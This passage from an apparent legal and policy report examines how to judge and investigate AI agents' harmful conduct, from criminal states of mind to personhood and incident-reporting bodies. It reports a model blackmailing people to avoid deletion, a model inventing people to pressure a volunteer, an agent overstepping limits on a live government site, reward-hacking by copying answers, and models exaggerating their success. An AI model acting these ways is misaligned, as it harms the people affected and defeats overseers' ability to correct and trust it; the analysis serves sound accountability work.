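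Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants, who read about harm from AI systems and judged the system, its designers and its users. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much participants blamed any of them. Participants blamed designers and users more when they considered the system unfair or harmful. The studies did not test the effect of a detailed report on why a system had failed, which might be different.

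Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to imagine that they were jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. That share rose to 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, but fell to 49% when participants also learned how often the system's alarms were false. In the cancer case, the same information reduced the share only from 79% to 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The false-alarm rate gave participants a reason to excuse the radiologist, because a careful doctor might well overrule a system that is often wrong.

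## Can a machine's own conduct be judged?

Investigators of the 2026 incidents judged the AI models as well as the people around them. Anthropic called one of its models reckless and later called the same model's conduct in another incident severely dishonest. Those words normally describe people, and it is not obvious what they mean when applied to software.

### Conduct, fault and legal status

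A traffic officer could watch footage of a delivery robot and find that it failed to give way to a cyclist. She would be judging its conduct against a rule, as she would a human rider's. Saying that the robot was at fault adds the claim that it deserves blame. The cyclist could sue the robot itself only if the law treated it as a legal party, able to own property and answer claims in court.

The officer's finding requires neither fault nor legal status, and one can exist without the other. A newborn baby, for example, can own a house but cannot be at fault for anything.

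*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries. The test is whether the model's conduct would have amounted to negligence, a deliberate civil wrong or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done the same. The developer would pay, so the court would not have to blame the model or treat it as a person. But many crimes depend on the offender's state of mind, so the court would still have to decide what counts as intention or knowledge in a model.

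### Four states of mind

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template for their criminal law, ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy. The table applies simplified versions of these to the museum's agent, which paid a forged invoice after the bank warned that the account name did not match. The last column lists a possible test an investigator could use for each.

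| State of mind | Meaning | In the museum's case | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to cause the harm | The agent pays in order to enrich the forger | Give it the glazier's real account number and see whether it still pays the forger |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the harm will follow | The agent is sure that the invoice is forged | See whether it still lists the glazier's real bill as unpaid |
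| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent sees that fraud is likely but pays to meet the deadline | Vary the stated chance of fraud and see whether its reasoning and its payments change |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | The agent misses a danger that a careful clerk would notice | Give careful clerks the same records and compare |

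An investigator assessing recklessness can sometimes calculate whether a risk was justified. Suppose the bank warns that 20% of such mismatches turn out to be fraud, and that paying the glazier late would cost the museum £25. Paying at once risks an average loss of £960 (20% of £4,800). The risk would be worth taking only if the chance of fraud were below about 0.5%.

If the agent pays equally often whether the stated risk is 1%, 20% or 90%, the risk is not affecting its decision. It might have overlooked the figure, which would be negligence at most. But if its written reasoning mentions the danger more often as the figure rises, while it pays just as often, recklessness is the better description. Mythos 5 showed a similar pattern when Anthropic added evidence that its target was real.

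O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for knowledge, under which a model "knows" any information it was given during a run. They compare this with the legal rule that a company has notice of what is in its own records. A court could apply their rule easily, but the rule would often treat negligence as knowledge. An agent may read millions of words in one run, and a warning among them might have had no effect on what it did.

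The test for negligence requires the least speculation about a model's inner workings. O'Keefe and colleagues propose asking what a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected to happen. But if the standard is lowered to match a weak model's cognitive abilities, a model that overlooks most warnings is never negligent. The museum would care more about whether the agent was as careful as the clerk it replaced.

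One of the cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* resembles negligence. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make another model better at mathematics in general. Kimi often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. When the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that it had shown poor judgement rather than set out to cheat.

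A successful reminder doesn't prove negligence, though, because it can work either by pointing out a risk the model had missed or by making the model give more weight to a risk it had already noticed. Mythos 5, which Anthropic called reckless, also usually stopped when Anthropic reminded it which systems it was allowed to attack.

### Where "misalignment" and "mistake" are too coarse

Harm that a model causes purposely or knowingly usually counts as misalignment, in which the model knows that it is violating the user's intent. Negligent harm usually counts as a mistake, in which the model does not realise that it is causing harm. Recklessness fits neither category, because an agent that thinks there is a one-in-five chance of fraud is aware of the danger but does not know that it is acting against the museum's wishes.

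These definitions also leave out harm the user wants. Suppose the museum's director tells the agent to send donors a false account of how it spent their money. If the agent obeys, it knows it is deceiving the donors, so it has not made a mistake. It is also doing what its user intends, so it is not misaligned in this sense. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that will break the law for their users "AI henchmen". A criminal court would consider what the agent knew about the harm to the donors, not its loyalty to the director.

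A single transcript may not contain enough evidence to distinguish misalignment from a mistake. Some models tend to make their work look successful when it is not, and the essay leaves open whether this is misalignment or a lack of ability. It suggests measuring how the tendency changes with task difficulty and oversight. If a model exaggerates its success mostly when nobody is likely to check, lack of ability is a poor explanation.

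The researchers also tried a way to check whether tests for knowledge work. In their task, an agent has to repay a friend $500. One version of the agent has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The other version does the task honestly, but the researchers then edit its records so that the wrong address appears everywhere. Both versions seem to have sent the money to the same wrong address, but only the first did so deliberately. A good test should find knowledge only in that version.

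### "Reckless" and "dishonest"

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* referred to its models' willingness to take harmful actions. The company's September assessment called the same problem recklessness. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used "reckless" as shorthand for ignoring explicit or common-sense safety constraints.

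As shorthand, "reckless" describes only a model's behaviour. A model could break a constraint it had never noticed, and criminal law would not call that reckless. The September assessment also tested how Mythos 5 responded to signs of danger, so its use of the word is closer to the legal meaning. It would still be clearer to say that the model attacked about as often after it received evidence that its target was real. An engineer could act on that finding without deciding whether the model deserved blame.

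Whether the word "dishonesty" applies depends more heavily on what the model knew. During the British AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a software volunteer. Inventing identities is deceptive behaviour, but a person who does it in a role-playing game is not being dishonest. Anthropic's phrase "a severe form of dishonesty" therefore makes sense only if the model had some grasp that the volunteer might be real. The institute found that the model often attacked in cases where, if asked, it said an attack would harm real people, which is evidence that it had this understanding.

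Describing a model with a word like "reckless" doesn't have to mean that the model deserves blame, and it doesn't reduce the responsibility of the company that built and tested it. But readers may take "the model was reckless" much as they would take "the driver was drunk", as an explanation that moves blame away from everyone else.

### Questioning a car about what it would have done

Investigators can prove mathematically what some programs would have done in other circumstances. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid that lets investigators question a program's decisions as a lawyer questions a witness. They tested it on a simulated crash.

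A self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. The other car is signalling a right turn, and the self-driving car pulls out. The other car goes straight on, and they collide. Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the self-driving car that all behaved this way, but for different reasons. The table shows the answers that would distinguish them.

| Version | What training rewarded | Could a different signal have kept it still? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling? |
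|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashes | Yes | No |
| Impatient | Speed only | No | No |
| Pathological | Mainly causing crashes | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

To ask about the signal, the investigator starts with the car's log, which records every input at the moment the car pulled out. She keeps every input fixed except the signal, which can take any of its three values. She then rules out the logged value, since she already knows what the car did in that case.

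The tool works through the car's program without choosing a particular signal. Whenever the program could go two ways, the tool follows both and notes what would have to be true for each. This produces a logical formula that covers every possible route through the program, of which there were three. A second program, called a solver, then looks for values that satisfy all of these conditions:

- the inputs match the investigator's scenario;
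- they differ from what actually happened;
- the program follows its own rules;
- the car stays still.

The solver finds such a case for the standard car within eight seconds and shows it to the investigator. It proves that no such case exists for the other two cars, which means they would have pulled out regardless of the signal.

The investigator has to choose her questions well. When Judson and colleagues also let the other car's position vary, the standard and pathological cars could both stay still in at least one case, so that question no longer distinguished the two. The number of routes also rose from three to 19, and the time needed to answer the question for the standard car rose from about eight seconds to 195.

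The tool examines the whole program, not just the part that learned from data. In another example, software estimated a patient's health risk from height and weight. It expected metres and kilograms but received inches and pounds, so it calculated a body mass index about 700 times too low and classified the patient as low risk. The learned part had processed the wrong number correctly, so an investigator who tested only that part would have missed the fault.

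Judson and colleagues observe that courts cannot directly examine a human defendant's past thoughts, so courts infer purpose from whether the facts are consistent with purposeful behaviour. The researchers do not claim that their cars have minds. The word "pathological" describes how the car behaves across many situations, and the person or company in control of the car is accountable for that behaviour.

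### Why the method does not carry over to language models

Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks, the kind inside language models, for future work. The solver would have to analyse billions of calculations for each piece of text, and even the small cars took much longer when one input could take a range of values. The tool also relies on the same inputs always producing the same decision, which is not true of most language models.

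The questions are also harder to state. A turn signal has three settings, but a 20-token warning from a bank could take 10^100 forms if the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The investigator would need a formula that picks out the warnings that mean "this may be fraud". Deciding whether an agent deceived a volunteer requires interpretation, whereas a program can represent a car staying still as a single value. The tool also examines one decision at a time and does not model how the world reacts, but an agent acts over many steps, with people and websites responding in between.

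Investigators of language models rely on resampling, which gives estimates instead of proofs. If an agent pays an invoice in all 200 reruns with a stronger warning, the investigator can be 95% confident that it would refuse less than about 1.5% of the time with that warning. She can't conclude that no warning would have stopped it, because she has tried only one.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law give AI agents duties of their own. They use "legal actor" to mean something that can act in the eyes of the law and has legal duties, whether or not it has rights. They argue that an AI agent could have duties without rights, because children and people in comas have rights but fewer duties than most adults. They acknowledge that the main historical precedent for this is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also leave open whether some AI systems might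 one day have interests that deserve protection.

O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument on what an agent can do. People blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. An AI agent that can read a law and change its behaviour to comply is like that knife. They would require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Government officials often have legal immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak safeguard.

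For offences that require a guilty mind, one proposal is to let a court consider all the evidence together, including instructions, training, written reasoning and scientific tests. Alternatively, lawmakers could write separate offences for AI agents that don't require a guilty mind. For example, an agent would commit the AI version of a deceptive business practice if it made a false statement to obtain someone's property and a reasonable person in its position would have expected the harm. This would avoid some hard questions about machine minds and still protect the customer.

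*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Spain's "entities without legal personality" as an existing parallel. Spanish tax law, for example, can treat an estate not yet divided among its heirs as a taxpayer. An entity can therefore have duties without full legal personhood, but an estate has property and heirs from which the state can collect. An AI agent normally has neither, so its duties would have little force unless a person or company had to make sure it met them.

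Giving the agent its own duty, in addition to the developer's, provides courts with a standard for the agent's conduct, so that a company cannot escape a rule by replacing a human employee with software. Lawmakers could get much the same result by holding the company to the standard that would apply to a human employee. The duty would matter more as a rule the agent follows when its user asks for something illegal.

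### Should an AI system be a legal person?

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The Commission did not propose such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament opposed legal personality for AI.

The strongest argument for AI personhood involves a system with no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. The paper compares the agent to a ship, which a court can seize under maritime law and sell to pay a claim, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money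 or "arrest" its software.

Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can divide up. A company can own property and sign contracts but cannot vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. On this view, a law could let victims bring claims against an AI agent without giving it any right to free speech or continued existence.

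The comparisons with ships and companies have limits. A ship is valuable and exists in one place, while someone can copy an agent's software before a court seizes it. Companies consist of people, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that courts can ultimately trace a company's decisions to them. It also points out that software already trades and makes contracts for people without being a legal person, and warns that electronic personhood could produce "responsibility without retribution".

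Personhood could also leave victims worse off. Suppose a company sets up its trading agent as a separate legal person with $10,000, and the agent causes a loss of $2 million. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover half a cent for every dollar they lost. Compulsory insurance could solve this, but lawmakers could require the company to buy the same insurance without making the agent a person.

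In an address at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) called machines tools, not persons. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the English text, in which he warned that legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave victims to confront "a faceless entity". He also argued that AI systems have no experiences, bodies or inner understanding of responsibility. The warning about victims does not depend on that argument, because someone who thinks an AI system might be conscious can still object to a law that lets its owner avoid paying for the harm it does.

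Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that exclude AI systems from personhood. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do the same, and would also declare AI systems incapable of consciousness and bar them from owning property or running companies. California's AB 316 addresses responsibility for harm more directly by barring companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

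Existing company law might provide a way around a ban on AI personhood. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes work by the legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki on putting an AI system in charge of a limited liability company. The company would be the legal person, but the AI system would make its decisions. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require every company to have a human in charge.

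A register may also offer a way to deal with ownerless agents without granting them personhood. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes one that would accept only agents with a clear owner. An agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its credentials, and banks and other services in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. This could stop an ownerless agent before it did more harm, but it would not compensate anyone the agent had already injured, and services outside the scheme could still accept it. The proposal leaves open whether the law should ever recognise such agents as persons.

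### Retraining, withdrawal and deletion

Courts punish offenders to reform them, to give them what they deserve, to keep dangerous ones away from victims, and to deter other people. Measures against a model can serve some of these aims.

| Measure | What it could achieve | Main weakness | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Correct the behaviour | The model may behave better only when it recognises a test | Replaces the version that did the harm, unless the developer keeps a copy |
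| Withdrawal | Stop further harm from copies that the developer controls | Cannot recall weights that others have downloaded | Preserves the model if the developer stores it |
| Deletion | Also prevent theft or later reuse of the developer's copies | Adds little protection if the developer has already secured the model | Destroys the chance to rerun the model or examine its activations |

Nobody has shown that punishing one model deters another the way a prison sentence might deter a thief. A threat can even backfire. In most runs of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.1, the model blackmailed people who were about to delete it. Developers can change a model's behaviour directly through training, so they have less need for threats.

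It is also unclear what a court would punish. The weights that produced Mythos 5's nine bad runs in the British institute's exercise also produced 34 other runs and useful work for many customers. A court could instead punish one agent with its own memory and tools, but deleting that agent would not prevent the same model from doing the same thing elsewhere.

Deletion makes more sense as a penalty for the company. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. The order took away what the company had gained by misusing the data, and did not depend on the models having done anything wrong.

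Deleting a model may satisfy victims who want to see a wrongdoer punished, but if models have no interests, the model does not suffer from being deleted. Deletion would need a much stronger justification if the law ever recognised that a model had interests of its own.

Deleting a model hampers investigators, because saved transcripts and files are of little use for experiments without it. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 in July, it could not have run many of the experiments that led it to withdraw its first explanation.

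Storing a model takes far less equipment than running it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model again also requires permission, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have.

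## How should a standing process for machine conduct be designed?

Outside investigators can usually examine a harmful AI agent only if its developer lets them. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They and others want a permanent process, but their proposals differ on its purpose and who would run it.

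An invented incident illustrates the differences. A hospital tells an AI agent to merge duplicate patient records and free up storage before an upgrade. Overnight the agent deletes 6,000 records and their backups, and staff can restore all but 900 from an older copy. One of the missing records included a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor gives that patient penicillin, and she spends three days in intensive care.

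### Learning or accountability

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) identifies seven dimensions of a reporting system and examines nine cases from safety-critical industries. The table applies each dimension to the hospital.

| Dimension | A choice it raises in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learn how to prevent such deletions, or hold someone accountable for this one |
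| Who submits and receives reports | The hospital or the developer submits; a regulator or a body without powers to punish receives |
| Type of incident | Only injuries to patients, or lost data too |
| How far the risk materialised | Only deletions that happened, or also attempts that a safeguard stopped |
| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary reports |
| Anonymity | Whether a nurse or an engineer can report without giving a name |
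| Action after the report | File it, investigate it or warn other hospitals |

The policy goal influences most other choices. An agency that wants to learn needs people to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed, and it will receive more of these reports if it accepts them anonymously and cannot punish anyone. An agency that wants to hold companies accountable needs names, and it has to compel reports from companies that would rather stay silent.

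The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes collecting incident reports through several channels. It found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It therefore recommends a single national framework that combines mandatory reporting by companies for certain incidents, voluntary reporting for other cases, and a channel for the public and journalists. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents, as transport boards do. Using several channels would require more sorting, because a hospital, a nurse and a local newspaper might all report the same incident.

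### What should start an inquiry?

The simplest trigger for an investigation is a level of harm, such as a death or a serious injury, but investigators then have to wait until someone gets hurt. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a wider test in voluntary guidance that three American agencies published in October 2026. Under that guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if this affects nobody outside the developer.

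According to Hoefer, one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website in May and August, after the mock-up form it was supposed to practise on failed to open. The department processed none of them, so a test based on harm would have missed the event.

The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. This exclusion is sensible for classifying finished cases but works poorly for deciding which cases to open. On the first morning, the hospital cannot know whether someone hid an instruction in a patient's file telling the system to delete records. The decision to open a case should depend on what staff can see immediately, such as how many records are missing.

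An agency could also use a severity scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of a scale for loss of control. If the scale were published, companies would know what to expect, but they would also have a reason to describe an event as just below a threshold.

Whether harm reaches a threshold depends on how the agency counts incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Suppose an update causes agents in 40 hospitals to delete 150 records each. If the threshold is 1,000 records, no hospital reaches it, although together they have lost 6,000. Grouping reports by model version would reveal the pattern, as long as hospitals record it.

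Reporting deadlines also do nothing about harm that nobody has noticed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A channel for nurses and patients to report harm would therefore help detect it.

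### Who should investigate, and who should pay?

| Investigator | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the system and can start within hours | Judges its own work |
| Outside researchers, by invitation | Technical skill and some distance from the company | Need the company's consent, and may want another invitation |
| A panel of officials, developers and experts | Combines their knowledge | Gives the developer influence over the findings |
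| A permanent agency | Can compel evidence and build up experience | Needs a law, steady funding and time to recruit |
| A legislative committee | Can question executives in public | Has little technical capacity |

These options can be used in sequence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, argues that a developer should reach a preliminary conclusion quickly but not certify its own account as final. Anthropic's experience supports that advice, because in September it reversed its first explanation of the Mythos 5 attack after less than two months.

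Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, designed a joint panel for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test products under relaxed rules while officials watch. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, officials, developers and industry experts would look for the root causes of AI incidents together, aiming for prevention rather than enforcement. Companies in the sandbox would pledge to publish the findings. Utah has some leverage over these companies because it offers them relief from its rules, but it would have none over developers that stayed out of the sandbox. This would be a serious gap if the least careful companies stayed out.

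Outside researchers have to win the trust of politicians as well as companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. A public agency with open appointments might avoid that complaint, but it would have its own conflict of interest when the government had used the system, as in the Minab strike.

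Congress has tried to investigate too. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with a deadline of 1 October (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley also chaired a hearing on 30 September and said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, and told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Much of what he could tell them came from an investigation that OpenAI had chosen to allow.

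Investigators need funding that the company under investigation cannot withhold. METR relies on donors, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, partly for investigating incidents. Donations keep it independent of the developers but may not last. Tax funding is steadier, though a hostile legislature can cut it. A compulsory levy on all large developers would spread the cost and prevent any of them from withdrawing, but careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Computing alone can be expensive. The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of credit, so ten on that scale would need about $4 million.

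### What access do investigators need?

In July 2026 METR set out what an outside investigation should answer and what it would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first covers what the agent did, how its reasoning changed, whether it deceived people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers how the behaviour arose and whether the developer's planned fix would work. The table adapts these questions to the hospital and lists the access that would help to answer them.

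| Question | Access |
|---|---|
| When did the agent decide to delete the backups, and did it try to hide this? | Complete transcripts, or a working copy of its surroundings |
| Would it also have deleted records if staff had told it to stop? | Permission to run the model |
| Which safeguards were on? | Interviews with staff, checked against logs |
| Had training rewarded it for freeing up storage at any cost? | An AI classifier run over the training data |
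| Did those training examples cause the behaviour? | A model retrained without them |

METR treats the retraining experiment as optional, for especially thorough investigations. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. An early answer to the question about safeguards would help the hospital, since other hospitals may be running the same agent that night.

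Companies can grant this access voluntarily, agree to it as a condition of a contract, or be compelled by law to provide it. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but objected to OpenAI's terms, and proposed compulsory investigations for incidents above a set level of severity. Arnold and Llerena would let a federal body compel documents and testimony, examine the systems, and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, the body would open investigations only on clear triggers and keep them to the incident in question. Investigators might then miss patterns that are visible only across several incidents.

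Legal powers also work badly if investigators do not know what to demand. Wijk and colleagues discovered partway through their work that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, and OpenAI then helped find them. A company that handed over only what the exact wording of a subpoena required might have left them with just the first batch.

### One body or two?

Suppose a single body both explains the hospital incident and punishes those responsible. It demands internal messages and finds that an engineer at the developer had warned that the agent sometimes treated backups as duplicates. The hospital's log shows that an IT manager gave the agent administrator rights at 10.40 p.m. The manager fears for his job, so on his lawyer's advice he says only that he followed the supplier's instructions. The developer hands over what the law requires but runs no experiments of its own, because the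 body could use the results against it.

Five months later, the body fines the developer for ignoring the warning and the hospital for lax controls. The patient has one public account of what went wrong, which her lawyers can use. But the body had enough evidence for a fine before it learned why the manager had granted those rights or whether the agent knew it should keep the backups, so other hospitals may repeat the mistake.

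Now suppose a safety board explains the incident and a separate regulator decides on penalties, with a rule on what may pass between them.

| Material | Can the regulator use it? |
|---|---|
| Transcripts, logs, internal messages and the model | Yes, it can demand the originals |
| The methods and raw results of the board's experiments | Yes, and it can repeat them |
| What staff told the board in interviews | No, unless a judge finds that they lied or destroyed evidence |
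| The board's conclusion about the cause | It can read the published report but cannot use it as proof of fault |
| Signs of immediate danger to patients | Yes, at once |

The manager now tells the board that the agent had been asking him for approval about 200 times a night, and that colleagues at two other hospitals had dealt with this in the same way. The board reruns the agent 100 times under the original instructions, and it deletes the backups in 31 runs. When the instructions state that backups are not duplicates, it deletes them in none. This suggests that the agent misunderstood, although a plain instruction can also restrain an agent that already understood the backups were not duplicates. The board warns other hospitals within weeks and recommends that the developer combine the approval requests.

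The regulator can still fine the developer because of the engineer's message. Neither the regulator nor the patient's lawyers can use the manager's admission, which may be the best evidence against the hospital. The public pays for two teams, the hospital answers many questions twice, and the two bodies may reach different conclusions.

Two bodies would work better than one for this incident, because the most useful fact came from a frightened employee. The advantage shrinks when transcripts and reruns supply nearly all the evidence, because the investigation then depends less on promising witnesses protection. A combined body may be good enough in those cases, and it would be cheaper for a small country or a minor incident.

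A change in liability law could also reduce the conflict. Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The patient could then win compensation without proving carelessness or anything about the agent's intentions. The manager would still have reason to worry about his job, but his employer's lawyers would gain less from his silence.

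### How certain should the findings be?

A recommendation can rest on weaker evidence than a penalty. Suppose the board thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent knowingly defied its instructions. That is too low for a finding of defiance on the balance of probabilities, but it can still justify recommending stronger safeguards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains that a simple filter may stop a confused model but fail against a subversive one. If stronger safeguards cost £200,000 and would prevent a £3 million loss if the agent was defiant, they are worth buying at any probability of defiance above about 7%, so the board's 20% estimate is enough to recommend them.

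A single standard of proof would therefore be a poor fit for some of the board's findings. The board could instead report that the agent certainly deleted the backups, probably misunderstood its task, and possibly knew that staff would object. But headline writers may repeat the accusation without the "possibly".

The board should also publish the evidence behind each estimate. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Her subject is risk assessments, but the same problem affects findings about what an agent knew. An auditor can check accounts against an accepted standard, but an investigator of an AI agent may have to defend the method as well as the result.

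The developer, the hospital and the patient could all have the right to comment on a draft of the report and to ask for another experiment. This would catch mistakes, but a rich company could use it to delay the report, so the board would need to set a firm deadline. The patient would need an independent expert's help to use this right. The board might also ask one of its own analysts to argue for the most innocent explanation of the agent's behaviour, because a developer and a hospital that blame each other have little reason to test it.

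### Publication and recommendations

Companies object that a public report may reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to cause the same harm. Arnold and Llerena would legally protect some confidential information. The board could also delay publishing details of a security weakness until the developer had fixed it. In most cases, the board would still have plenty to publish. It could explain that the agent confused backups with duplicates without naming patients or describing the model's design.

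The objection is harder to answer when training caused the behaviour, because details of training are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The board could put those details in a confidential annex for the regulator and let a judge settle disputes, as the Vienna court could do with the credit agency's formula, but the public would then have to accept part of the explanation without being able to check it.

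A public process should give investigators or a court the final decision on what is published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They add that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. Such a disclosure is easy to make and shows readers how much control the company had. But if a company uses its veto, readers may never learn that a review existed.

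Someone also has to act on the report. If the board can only advise, as the NTSB does, the developer may ignore it. Binding recommendations would make the board a regulator, and after a second incident it would have to investigate its own rules. A middle course would be to require the developer to adopt each recommendation or explain publicly, within 90 days, why it had not. The American guidance calls for developers to strengthen their controls before a system resumes operation, but it is voluntary. The board should also rerun the hospital task on the repaired agent, though the agent may behave better because it recognises a test.

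### Does the aviation model fit?

There are far more AI failures than air crashes. Within leading AI companies alone, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An agency with ten teams, each taking four months per investigation, could finish 30 a year, or 1% of cases if it received 3,000 reports. But the NTSB also investigates most aviation events less thoroughly than a major crash, so limited capacity alone is not a reason to reject a similar agency for AI. The agency could study the gravest incidents and a random sample of the others. The sample might reveal a common fault that nobody had thought serious.

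AI failures are also more varied, since the same model may handle hospital records in one place and invoices in another. But many of these systems share components. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments. A finding about one popular model could therefore help thousands of organisations. A finding about one hospital's own scaffolding or access rules would be less useful to others.

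Another objection is that most of the people who understand advanced models work for the companies that make them. The NTSB has a similar problem with aircraft, so it borrows the manufacturers' engineers and supervises them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes placing outsiders inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The proposal concerns testing, but evaluators who already knew a company's systems could help investigators find the right records quickly. They might come to share the company's assumptions, so an agency should rotate them and keep them from judging incidents in systems they had approved.

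Aviation investigators can keep a wreck in a hangar, but a developer may retrain or withdraw a model within days. The agency would therefore need the power to make the developer keep a working copy, along with the software and tools that surrounded it. The developer could still withdraw the model from customers. Investigators would work on a secured computer at the company, which would lower the risk of theft but leave them dependent on the company's staff and equipment. Even with a preserved copy, a report could still be out of date when it appeared, so the agency would also need to issue early warnings and test its main findings on the current version.

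Candour may be the hardest thing to copy from aviation, because a frank report also helps plaintiffs and prosecutors, as Hoefer observes. On 29 September, about a month after the investigation at OpenAI appeared, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, seeking a court order against further intrusions, not damages. The group might well have sued anyway, because OpenAI had disclosed the attack in July. But other companies will still notice that the suit followed the investigation when they decide which investigators to let in.

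### What insurers could add

Insurers could require investigations of incidents that are too small for a public agency. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The hospital would then have a financial reason to preserve its logs and find the cause. Insurers would pool their findings in a shared database, and might require the next hospital that seeks coverage to show that its agent cannot delete backups.

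The Closed Claims Project offers some precedent. It pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned it into advice for doctors, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Because the project used claims that had already closed, candour could no longer affect the outcome of those cases. Waiting for claims to close would be a problem for AI, because the model in question might be obsolete by then. Trout and colleagues therefore also propose an anonymous reporting system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, based on one that NASA runs for aviation.

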